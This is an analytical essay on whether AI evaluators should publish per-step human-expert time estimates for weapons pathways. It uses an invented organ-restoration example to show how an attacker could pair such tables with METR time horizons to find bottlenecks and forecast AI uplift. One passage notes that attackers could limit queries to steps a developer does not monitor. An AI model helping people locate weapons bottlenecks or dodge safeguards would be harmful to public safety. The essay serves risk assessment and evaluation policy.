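# Information hazards of publishing step-level duration estimates for weapons pathways

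## What is a step-level duration estimate, and who needs one?

A step-level duration estimate is an estimate of how long a person of stated skill would take to complete one named step of a larger task. Builders and project managers make such estimates routinely. In AI safety the term has a narrower use. People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities sometimes lay out the sequence of steps a person would have to complete to cause a given harm, called a pathway, and estimate how many hours a trained person would need for each step. The pathways at issue lead to biological and chemical weapons.

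The main users are evaluators, who work inside AI companies, at government institutes and at independent nonprofits. They want the figures because the companies building the most capable systems have set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count twelve companies that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. In the same year, several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such test results leave much uncertain, and both developers and critics of where they drew the line could argue their case better if they could name the steps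 a model might help with and how much skilled work each one represents.

### Hours of work and days on the calendar

Take an invented and harmless project, the restoration of a pipe organ in a village church. Suppose an experienced organ builder puts these figures on it:

| Step | Human-expert time | Elapsed time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey the instrument and list its faults | 8 hours | 1 day |
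| Take down and clean the pipes | 40 hours | 7 days |
| Cut new boards and let them settle | 1 hour | 7 days |
| Put new leather on the bellows | 16 hours | 10 days |
| Voice and tune the pipes | 80 hours | 14 days |

Human-expert time is the working hours a skilled person would need for a task, used as a measure of its length. Elapsed time is the calendar time from the start to the end of a step, including waiting. One can't be used in place of the other because a step can take little work and still last a long time. Cutting the boards takes an hour, but they then need a week to adjust to the damp of the church. That step makes up less than 1% of the project's 145 working hours, but 18% of the 39 days the project lasts if each step waits for the one before. If the builder cleans pipes while the boards adjust, the project takes 32 days and the same number of working hours.

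METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives a real example on the web page where it posts its measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One round of test runs should in theory take about a day, but with restarts, repairs and human review of suspicious results, the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

The distinction matters for AI because AI help mostly reduces the hours of work. Good advice may save a builder days of puzzling over a fault, but it won't make glue dry faster. The distinction also affects which step counts as the bottleneck, the step that most limits whether or how fast someone can complete a pathway. For an expert with a deadline, that might be the bellows, where most of the ten days is drying time. For an amateur, it might be the voicing, which they may never get right however long they have.

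### The time horizon

The best-known measure of AI ability by length of task is the time horizon, the length of task, in human-expert time, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues developed the measure at METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A "two-hour horizon" describes the difficulty of the task and is a poor guide to how long the machine runs, because AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. People often misread it as the time a system can run unattended.

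The method starts with people. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which ranged from choices that take a second to projects of 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, over more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours. For a task with human timings, they set its length at the geometric mean of the successful attempts (multiply the n times together and take the nth root, so that one very slow person counts for less). Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and they marked every run as a success or a failure against a standard set by human performance. Finally they fitted a curve for each system:

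p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's length in human-expert time, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half, so a task as long as the horizon has a predicted 50% chance of success. For a system with a horizon of 20 hours and a β of 1, using natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to h / (h + t), which gives 80% on a five-hour task and 20% on an 80-hour one. This system's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is realistic because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

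In early 2025 the best system tested, OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 the tasks were too short to measure the longest horizons well, and METR added a notice that anything above 16 hours was unreliable. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

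Those tasks have checkable answers. The models did worse on the work in the update that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Figures from a company's everyday work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone in October succeeded on 46% of research tasks that take a human two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. Read crudely, this suggests that agents have even odds of success on tasks of about two hours, compared with roughly forty on METR's suite.

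A horizon depends heavily on the kind of task, and also on whose hours the evaluator counts. On one set of METR's software fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined how errors in the human times would affect the results. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time shifts by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, which is a problem for anyone who wants to compare a single horizon with the duration of a single step.

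An extra hour of human time also doesn't add the same difficulty for AI everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

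### Why put dangerous steps in the same unit?

An evaluator who knows a system's horizon in hours can compare it with the estimated hours for each step. If the organ project were software, a system with a 40-hour horizon would have even odds of cleaning the pipes successfully, better odds on the survey and worse odds on the voicing.

The comparison also gives a rough date for when models will reach the 80 hours of voicing. From a 40-hour horizon, that takes one doubling, or 3.6 months at the recent pace. An evaluator who cares about 80% success, and assumes that the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, starts from 10 hours and needs three doublings, or about 11 months. Developers need this lead time because they cannot build and test safeguards in the week a model crosses a threshold. Kwa and colleagues point to such uses in their introduction, where they list the autonomous development of chemical,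 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons among the things sufficiently capable AI could do, and note that many developers have tied their safeguards to capability measurements.

The estimates have to be for steps because a total can mislead. METR treats a task as a coherent unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Likewise, the organ's 145 hours don't make it a 145-hour task. A system may be able to do some steps long before others, and the total doesn't show this.

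A serious objection to the comparison is that METR's horizons come from computer work, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An hour at a laboratory bench might correspond to much more or much less AI ability than an hour of programming. Also, in the case that most worries evaluators, a person does the physical work with an AI system's advice, whereas a horizon describes what the system completes alone.

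Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help, address that second problem directly. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. But accuracy on these problems doesn't show how much skilled labour a pathway contains or where in the pathway that labour falls, so an evaluator who wants to know how far a model is from the hardest step still needs some figure for that step.

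The shared unit is best used to make claims explicit enough to argue about. If a developer estimates that a step takes an expert 80 hours and that its model's horizon on similar work is 10 hours, a critic can dispute either number or whether the work is similar. The critic has much less to work with if the developer says only that "the model does not provide significant help."

### Estimating without a stopwatch

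METR's method requires timing someone as they do the task, which is mostly ruled out for steps toward a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid states to develop or produce such weapons, and national laws extend the ban to individuals. Even where some defensive research is lawful, a realistic trial could produce dangerous material or give someone practice in making it. Some evidence survives from old state programmes, but governments keep much of it classified, so those who have read it generally can't publish it or share it with an evaluator who lacks clearance.

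Expert judgement is the obvious replacement. An evaluator describes the step, specifies what skill and equipment to assume, and asks several specialists for a range. Most of the difficulty is in specifying the assumptions. An organ builder who pictures a familiar workshop will give a shorter estimate than one who pictures a cold church and borrowed tools, and both may be right.

An evaluator can also time a benign proxy, a harmless task chosen because it needs skills similar to those of a dangerous one. If nobody may touch the church's pipes, a builder could voice a practice set an eighth the size in a workshop. If that took 10 hours, the estimate for the church would be 80. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the practice set resembles the real one. The more closely a proxy resembles a dangerous step, the less harmless it is likely to be.

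Or the evaluator can break a step into parts that are harmless separately and time each one. For the bellows, this might mean 4 hours to measure and cut the leather, 5 to prepare and glue test strips, and 4 to stretch leather over a spare frame. These total 13 hours, but the real job took 16 because fitting the parts together and redoing a leaky seam took another three. Such estimates will tend to be low, because joining the parts takes time and mistakes in one part often show up only in the next.

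METR's timings also rest partly on estimates, so their advantage over these methods is smaller than it looks. In the original software study, researchers estimated times for 21 tasks that had no human timings. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Faisal reports that the human times in the November update are mostly estimates. Long tasks are expensive to time even when they are legal. With enough money, though, METR could go back and time a doubtful task, while an evaluator who doubts the figure for a dangerous weapons step can only ask more experts or try a different proxy. As a result, nobody can say with confidence how large the errors in the weapons estimates are.

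### What kind of hazard is a table of durations?

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), the standard account, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because this covers only true information, a badly wrong duration estimate is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, though it might still reassure a developer who ought to worry.

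Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or a blueprint for a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because sometimes learning that something is possible is enough to set a capable person to work on it. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already available. He reasons that an adversary must search through a vast number of possible ways to do harm, and that pointing out the potent ones shortens the search.

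A duration table could fall under any of these, depending on its contents. If the steps are already in textbooks and the table adds only durations, attention hazard fits best, since the figures may show a reader which step deserves the most effort. If the list of steps is itself new, or shows that a route people thought hopeless is feasible, the table also carries an idea hazard. Precise figures with their conditions attached, such as the equipment assumed and the number of failed attempts, come closer to a data hazard. Bostrom also describes template hazard, the harm that comes from offering something to imitate, and an ordered list of steps could serve as a template for a plan.

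He also sorts hazards by effect. Under that scheme, anything in the table that makes a would-be attacker more capable is an "enemy hazard."

None of this settles whether to publish. Bostrom says he is cataloguing the harms of information, not weighing them against its benefits. He also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden information is valuable. Redacting a single row of a table could have this effect.

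Redaction, tiered access and attestation are options between full publication and silence. Redaction means removing or blurring parts of a document before publishing it. Tiered access gives different groups different amounts of detail, under different conditions. An attestation is a public statement in which an independent party confirms that it has seen the withheld material and says what it concluded. Under each option, outsiders have to accept less than the full figures or trust someone who has seen them.

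Keeping these estimates private is hard to accept for anyone whose safety depends on the threshold. Suppose a developer commits to stronger safeguards once its model can complete the hardest step of a pathway, but doesn't disclose how long that step takes. If it takes an expert 20 hours, a model that can handle week-long tasks may already be able to complete it. If it takes 400 hours, the same model may be a year away. Outsiders can't tell which is true unless the developer publishes the estimate alongside the name of the step, but then the people the threshold is meant to stop can read it too.

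## What would a table of step durations tell an attacker?

As an illustration, suppose a town church has a bigger organ than the village's, in worse repair. An expert would need 254 hours to restore it, and these fictional figures show how the hours divide:

| Step | Human-expert time |
| --- | --- |
| Survey the instrument | 2 hours |
| Mend the keyboard | 4 hours |
| Cast a replacement for a lost pipe | 8 hours |
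| Put new leather on the bellows | 40 hours |
| Voice and tune the pipes | 200 hours |

The readers of this table, who stand in for an attacker, are volunteers with a little money, access to a public AI model and no experience with organs. They already know the five steps, so they learn only how many hours each one takes.

### Where the effort goes

A reader can see from the hours that voicing is 79% of the work and that the first three steps together are less than 6%. If the table listed only the names of the five steps, they would look about the same size.

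Suppose the volunteers can pay for 200 hours of a craftsman's time. Without the table, they might set aside 40 hours for each step. The first three steps would use only 14 of their 120 hours, while the 40 hours for voicing would cover a fifth of that work. With the table, the volunteers would spend all 200 hours on the voicing and do what they could of the rest themselves. In practice, they would notice the imbalance even without the table, because a craftsman who finished the survey in two hours would move on to something else. But by then they would already have hired someone, perhaps a leather worker who can't voice a pipe.

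Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. The hardest pieces to discover are the most hazardous because knowing them removes the most difficulty, and a piece is less hazardous when more of the others are unknown. A reader can learn from a duration which piece to look for, but not the piece itself. Reading that it takes 200 hours to voice a pipe doesn't teach anyone how to do it. Lewis and colleagues also point out that information can substitute for other resources, so people who are short of those resources may gain most from it. For the volunteers, the table replaces the money they would have spent finding out whom to hire.

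### What a public model can do

METR publishes time horizons for public models, so anyone with the durations can combine the two. Pretend for the moment that people restore organs on a computer. The curve from METR's method, with its slope counted per doubling, is then:

success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6 × log2(h / t)))

As before, t is the length of the task, here a single step, and h is the model's 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with the data of Kwa and colleagues. The longest 50% horizon that METR's earlier suite could measure reliably was 16 hours. For a model with that horizon, mending the keyboard, which takes 4 hours, is two doublings short of 16, so the exponent is −1.2 and the chance of success is 77%. The best models of late 2026 have horizons closer to 40 hours.

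| Step | Chance with a 16-hour horizon | Chance with a 40-hour horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey (2 hours) | 86% | 93% |
| Keyboard (4 hours) | 77% | 88% |
| Replacement pipe (8 hours) | 65% | 80% |
| Bellows (40 hours) | 31% | 50% |
| Voicing (200 hours) | 10% | 20% |
| All five, if independent | 1% | 7% |

The bottom row can understate an attacker's chance of success. It gives the chance that the model completes every step alone on the first attempt, assuming that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely. If the volunteers hire someone for the voicing, the 16-hour model has a 13% chance of completing the other four steps. If they instead give the model five independent tries at every step, and can tell when a try has succeeded, its chance of completing all five steps rises to about 35%.

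The retry figure is probably too high. The formula averages over tasks of a given length, and Kwa and colleagues found that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for AI. Models also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, so a model that fails at this voicing may fail every time. The volunteers also have no trained ear and may not recognize a well-voiced pipe.

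An attacker can use the individual rows, which suggest giving the model the first three steps, letting it attempt the bellows a few times, and saving the money for the voicing.

### When the other steps come within reach

Starting from a 16-hour horizon, models need 1.3 doublings to have a 50% chance of completing the bellows and 3.6 doublings for the voicing. If the horizon doubles every four months, that takes about 5 months for the bellows and about 15 for the voicing. Reaching an 80% chance takes about nine months longer for each.

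The estimate depends heavily on which doubling time is used. In January 2026 METR put it at 196 days for the whole period from 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. At these rates the voicing is nearly two years, 16 months, or 11 months away, respectively.

The starting point is even less certain. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If the horizon doubles every four months, the voicing is 21 months away starting from the bottom of that range and 6 months away starting from the top.

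Forecasts based on the long-run trend have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. The essay *i underestimated ai capabilities again* describes a prediction from early 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A model with an estimated 12-hour horizon was released almost immediately, and by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person a working week.

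An attacker can tolerate errors of this size, because the time between two steps coming within reach depends only on the ratio of their durations and the doubling time, not on the current horizon. Voicing takes five times as long as the bellows, so it comes within reach 2.3 doublings later, or about nine months, whether the horizon today is 5 hours or 66. Blurring the hours may therefore hide less than it seems to, because rough hours still give rough ratios.

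The volunteers could use the gap to decide what to practise. If a model will soon be able to handle the bellows, they can skip the leatherwork and start training their ears. They can also repeat the calculation with the same durations whenever METR posts a new horizon, so an old table stays useful. Lewis and colleagues recommend judging information by the hazard it is likely to pose later as well as now. For a duration table, that means considering the models that will exist while it is online.

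### Long steps and hard steps

The calculations above assume that longer steps are harder. This works fairly well on METR's tasks. In Kwa and colleagues' data, human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success. The assumption can fail badly elsewhere. METR (2026), a note on the limits of time horizons, mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs with real prices. A job's price should be a decent guide to the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and the note's writer, who helped develop the time horizon, still doesn't know why.

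The voicing might take a long time but still be easy. Suppose the organ has 2,000 pipes and each takes six minutes. The formula should then use six minutes as the task length, which gives the 16-hour model about a 99% chance of success on each pipe. It would spoil two dozen pipes, which someone could redo in an afternoon. The result would hardly change if each pipe took 25 minutes, because Fithian found that difficulty for AI is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that case, volunteers who had spent all their money on a voicer would have chosen the wrong step.

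Suppose an attempt to cast the lost pipe takes eight hours and only one in ten works. A usable pipe then takes ten attempts, or 80 hours, on average. A column headed "time per attempt" would show 8 hours and leave out the failures. A column headed "time to success" would show 80, which makes casting the second-longest step, ahead of the bellows. Individual results would vary widely around that average. About half of those who try would have a pipe within seven attempts, while one in ten would still have nothing after 22 attempts, or 176 hours.

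METR's task lengths are closer to time per attempt, because they come only from successful attempts. On the longer tasks in the original study, 272 of 558 human attempts failed. METR left these out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28–47%, which would turn a 16-hour horizon into one of 20 to 24 hours. This correction for software is modest compared with the tenfold correction for the pipe.

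An evaluator therefore has to choose between two flawed columns. Time per attempt is the better match for a time horizon, but it can hide the bottleneck. Time to success shows the bottleneck but counts repeated failures as one long task, so using it in METR's formula would understate what a model can do in one attempt. Publishing both would reveal the failure rate, since anyone can divide 80 by 8, and the volunteers could use that rate to work out how much tin to buy.

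A more accurate table is more useful to both outsiders and attackers. An outsider checking whether a developer has set its threshold at the right step needs to know the time to success, or at least be warned that a short step usually fails. An attacker wants the same information. If the table shows only time per attempt, both may look at the wrong step.

### From software to the workbench

Making a physical weapon involves physical work, and AI models' time horizons vary with the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to work other than software, including driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. METR's 2026 note puts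 Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours for software.

If organ restoration were as hard for AI as those visual tasks, the 16-hour horizon would fall to between 10 and 24 minutes, and the model's chance of completing the two-hour survey would drop from 86% to between 10% and 20%. An attacker who trusted the software figures would then badly overestimate how much the model could help.

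If horizons at the workbench grow as fast as they do in software, doubling every four months, a 40-fold gap would close in 21 months and a 100-fold gap in 27. Poor performance at the workbench would therefore delay the third inference by only about two years.

AI gains in coding and mathematics may not carry over to laboratory work. Developers train models on coding and mathematics largely by trial and error with automatic checks. This kind of training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review. A laboratory result can take days to confirm. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, the length of task that models could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

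Kwa and colleagues' results are more mixed. They scored tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as scarce resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. These were all software and research tasks, so the results don't show whether the same holds for laboratory work.

There is also an error in the other direction, because the volunteers can see and handle the organ themselves and need only advice. A model that would take years to restore an organ alone might already be able to talk someone through the survey.

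An attacker therefore has little reason to trust the percentages or dates. These doubts don't apply to the first inference, which doesn't rely on any measurement of AI. If the hours are accurate and include time spent on failed attempts, they show where a human team will spend its effort, whatever AI models can do.

### What attackers could work out anyway

A competent organ builder, who quotes for jobs all the time, could draw up the table in an afternoon, and the volunteers could have an AI model do it in a minute. If a table for a weapons pathway is as easy to produce, publishing the figures gives an attacker nothing new.

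Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where the attacker would have acquired the knowledge without the publication. An attacker might discover it independently, get it from another attacker, or read it when someone else publishes. They think a publisher should ignore the last possibility. If several evaluators each publish because the others probably will, they can all give the same excuse, and the figures are published anyway. Each should instead ask what it would want the whole field to do.

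Independent discovery is the serious part of the objection, but it is weaker than it seems because producing an estimate is much easier than knowing that it is right. The volunteers can't check a model's answer without doing much of the work, and METR found models weak at the kind of judgment needed to estimate a duration. If several organ builders have examined the steps and agreed on the hours, the volunteers no longer need to check. A trusted synthesis saves them that effort even if every fact in it was already in print.

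The table can also correct a mistaken plan. Suppose the volunteers wrongly believe that the bellows are the main obstacle and have put most of their money there. Without the table, they will end up with good bellows and an organ that sounds terrible. When the project is dangerous, this kind of mistake protects everyone else without any effort on their part, and an accurate table from a respected institute would remove that protection.

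How much sooner publication reveals something to an attacker matters even if the attacker would certainly have found it out eventually. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) gives an admittedly contrived example in which a new weapon design accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years and will become widely known in ten years regardless. Revealing it today would mean 30 years of exposure instead of 20, which would increase the design's contribution by half and raise total risk by 2.5%.

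The same calculation gives a different answer for a duration table, because the wait is likely to be shorter. If AI models will be able to produce equally trustworthy estimates in one year, publishing now increases the exposure over a five-year period by a quarter, from four years to five. If they can already do so, publishing adds no exposure. The objection is therefore stronger the better models are at estimating laboratory work.

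The risk of publishing a table also depends on who the likely attackers are. Lewis and colleagues argue that easily discovered information can be shared widely when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they probably know it already. Publicising the same information is risky when there are many unsophisticated attackers, since many of them would never have discovered it on their own.

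The objection is close to decisive for a state weapons programme, which belongs to the first group. Such a programme can employ specialists and time them at work, and its own figures will fit its staff and equipment better than an outsider's table could. It might learn something from the table about what evaluators believe, but it wouldn't need the table to find its bottleneck.

At the other extreme is someone who has no laboratory training and no colleagues who do. They couldn't produce the figures, and on their own they couldn't do much with them. Shevlane and Dafoe list several factors that limit how much a publication helps an attacker, including whether the attacker will read and understand it and how much else they would need to act on it. A duration table contains no methods, so this person would need a great deal more.

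The attackers who gain most are those in the middle range of capability, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". They can apply the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves. For a duration table, an example is a small group with real training in one or two of the steps and only vague ideas about the others. Such a group can recruit, buy equipment and change its plans, so it can respond if the table shows that it has been neglecting the step that will stop it. The table would save this group effort as well as correct its plan.

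AI models change which people could use a published table and would need it. They help some people carry out steps they couldn't before, which makes the table useful to them. They also help some people estimate durations themselves, so those people no longer need it. It isn't known which effect is larger. The novices studied by Zhang and colleagues made gains with a model's help, which is some evidence for the first effect. METR found that models lag on judgment, which suggests that the second is slower to arrive. If both findings carry over to laboratory work, more people could use a published table today than a few years ago, and the number would fall at some later point.

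### Attackers and defenders with the same table

Even a table that helps attackers might be worth publishing if it helps defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether each side would have had the knowledge anyway and whether it can use it. For defenders, they also ask whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to spread.

Software flaws do well on this test. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers have borrowed their arguments for openness from computer security without checking that those conditions hold in AI. They contrast software flaws with a discovery, published in 2003, of how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock systems, building by building. The imbalance favours attackers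 even more with nuclear weapons, because knowing a centrifuge design doesn't help defenders build bunkers.

Whether a duration table helps defenders depends on what the bottleneck is. If the hardest step needs something that only a few suppliers sell, those suppliers can watch for suspicious orders, though an evaluator could also warn them privately. If it needs a skill that anyone can practise, knowing that it takes 200 hours doesn't help defenders choose a particular defence.

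AI developers have a more direct use for the figures, because they can build safeguards around the steps where a model would help most. But they are also the people most likely to have the figures already, and publication does little for a defender who paid for the study. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about Facebook, which employs enough AI researchers that it would probably discover for itself what it needs to defend its platform. Publication may even help an attacker get past the safeguards, since a table showing which steps worry a developer also reveals which requests the developer is likely to watch. A group could then limit its questions to the steps that attract less attention.

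The remaining defenders, who don't have the figures, are critics, regulators and researchers outside the companies. They can't patch anything, but they can tell a developer that it has misjudged the hardest step or set a threshold in the wrong place. Lewis and colleagues hold that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, and that information clarifying the hazard is very valuable. A duration table clarifies the hazard for everyone who reads it, and the security case for publishing the table depends mostly on what these outsiders would do with it.

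## What is lost when the durations are kept secret?

Outsiders could use published durations to check whether a capability threshold is set correctly, find errors in the estimates, forecast when developers will need safeguards, and decide where to spend money on defence. Some of these uses need a figure for each step, but those that need only a total, or no durations at all, do less to justify the risk of publishing the whole table.

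### Is the threshold in the right place?

Suppose a developer promises to add safeguards once its model's 50% horizon reaches 100 hours, and publishes only the total for the town church's organ, 254 hours. If the five steps took equal time, about 51 hours each, a model at that threshold would have a 64% chance of completing any one of them, and the safeguards would come too late. But if the voicing takes 200 hours, as it actually does, the model would have only a 35% chance of completing it, and the developer might be able to defend the threshold. An outsider who has only the total can't tell which case applies. To judge the threshold, they need the step-level figures, or at least the figure for the longest step.

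Anthropic already states one threshold in hours, for a less sensitive ability. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reports their safety tests, sets a checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. One test is a task that METR has made public. The other is a set of 42 real software problems, each estimated to take more than an hour, and a model must solve over half. Claude Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of them. Anyone can look at the tasks, dispute the hours, or compare the checkpoint with METR's measured horizons.

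The threshold for biological weapons is much harder to check because Anthropic didn't publish the threat analysis behind it. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic wrote that its analysis indicated that a fivefold improvement would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8-fold or less would keep risk at acceptable levels.

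In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) objected that readers couldn't tell where these thresholds came from. They also noticed that five times 25% is 125%, so if the highest possible score is 100%, no group could have reached the upper threshold, however much the model helped. Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether this was a mistake, because Anthropic had published neither the rubric nor the range of scores.

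The system card supports them. It also gives the upper threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. If raw uplift is simply the difference between the two scores, the group with the model would have needed to score 105%. Ho and Berg guess that it is the difference divided by the higher score. In that case, 0.8 is equivalent to a fivefold improvement, and the group would again have needed 125%.

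The card suggests a possible explanation. Anthropic calls text-based trials much weaker proxies for real-world scenarios, but says it "adopted a similar uplift threshold" to be conservative. The multiple of five may therefore come from an analysis of real attacks, where the starting chance of success could be tiny and a fivefold rise is possible. Anthropic would then have applied it to a written test on which people without AI help already scored 25%. This is only a guess. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published that September, describes the trial again but still doesn't explain the threshold.

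The lower threshold mattered more in practice. At 2.53, Claude Opus 4 was in the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company thought the result was too close to rule out the danger and released the model with extra safeguards. If the internet group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.8, and Anthropic gives that score a margin of 13 points either way. Ho and Berg concluded that the company was largely justified in adding the safeguards. They also credited it with disclosing more than its rivals, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had given no clear risk thresholds for individual tests.

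Others have made similar complaints about the field as a whole. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, and OpenAI doesn't say what results would change its mind. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) scored model reports against STREAM, a reporting standard, and found that the description of any one test generally met far fewer criteria than the best current practice.

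To solve the 125% puzzle, though, readers needed the range of scores and an explanation of how Anthropic had arrived at five, not step durations. Anthropic could have given the range without revealing anything about weapons. Ho and Berg accept that some details are dangerous to publish, but they think information hazards are "unlikely to be the full story". The episode is good evidence that outsiders will check a threshold if they can, but it does little to show that they need a duration for every step.

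A published derivation doesn't have to contain durations either. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, Righetti (2025) estimated how much the risk of an attack by an individual or a very small group would rise if AI systems reached certain levels of ability. He estimated his model's six parameters from historical cases, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and expert interviews. He put the chance of an epidemic from such an attack at 0.15% a year, rising to 1.0% if AI reached those levels and nobody added safeguards. The 90% range for the second figure is 0.15% to about 13%.

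Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) then reviewed his report and gave their own estimates, with similar medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. They may have anchored on his numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eleven independent estimates would be. The ranges are also so wide that the similarity of the medians is limited evidence.

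Righetti estimates the added harm at about $100 billion a year, which meets OpenAI's own definition of "severe harm". He also published a calculator in which readers can enter their own assumptions, so someone who thinks a threshold is too high can point to the assumption they reject. This kind of model can show whether an ability is dangerous enough to need a threshold, but not how close a system with a 40-hour horizon is to having that ability. An outsider would want the step durations to judge that.

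### Finding errors

Errors in a total can cancel out. Suppose a second organ builder also estimates 254 hours for the town organ, but gives 200 to the bellows and 40 to the voicing. The two builders agree on the total but disagree about the bottleneck. The people best placed to spot a mistake may know only one step. A leather worker can say that 200 hours is far too long for the bellows, but will have no opinion on how long it takes to restore an organ. Of all the uses, finding errors most clearly requires the individual rows and the assumptions behind them.

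The fullest public attempt at this kind of openness is in cybersecurity. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model splits an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and calculates the yearly harm as:

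harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances for the individual steps, each on the condition that the step before it succeeded.

For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers invited estimated how these numbers would change with AI systems of different abilities. For each number, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They worked alone, met online to argue over their differences, and then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts.

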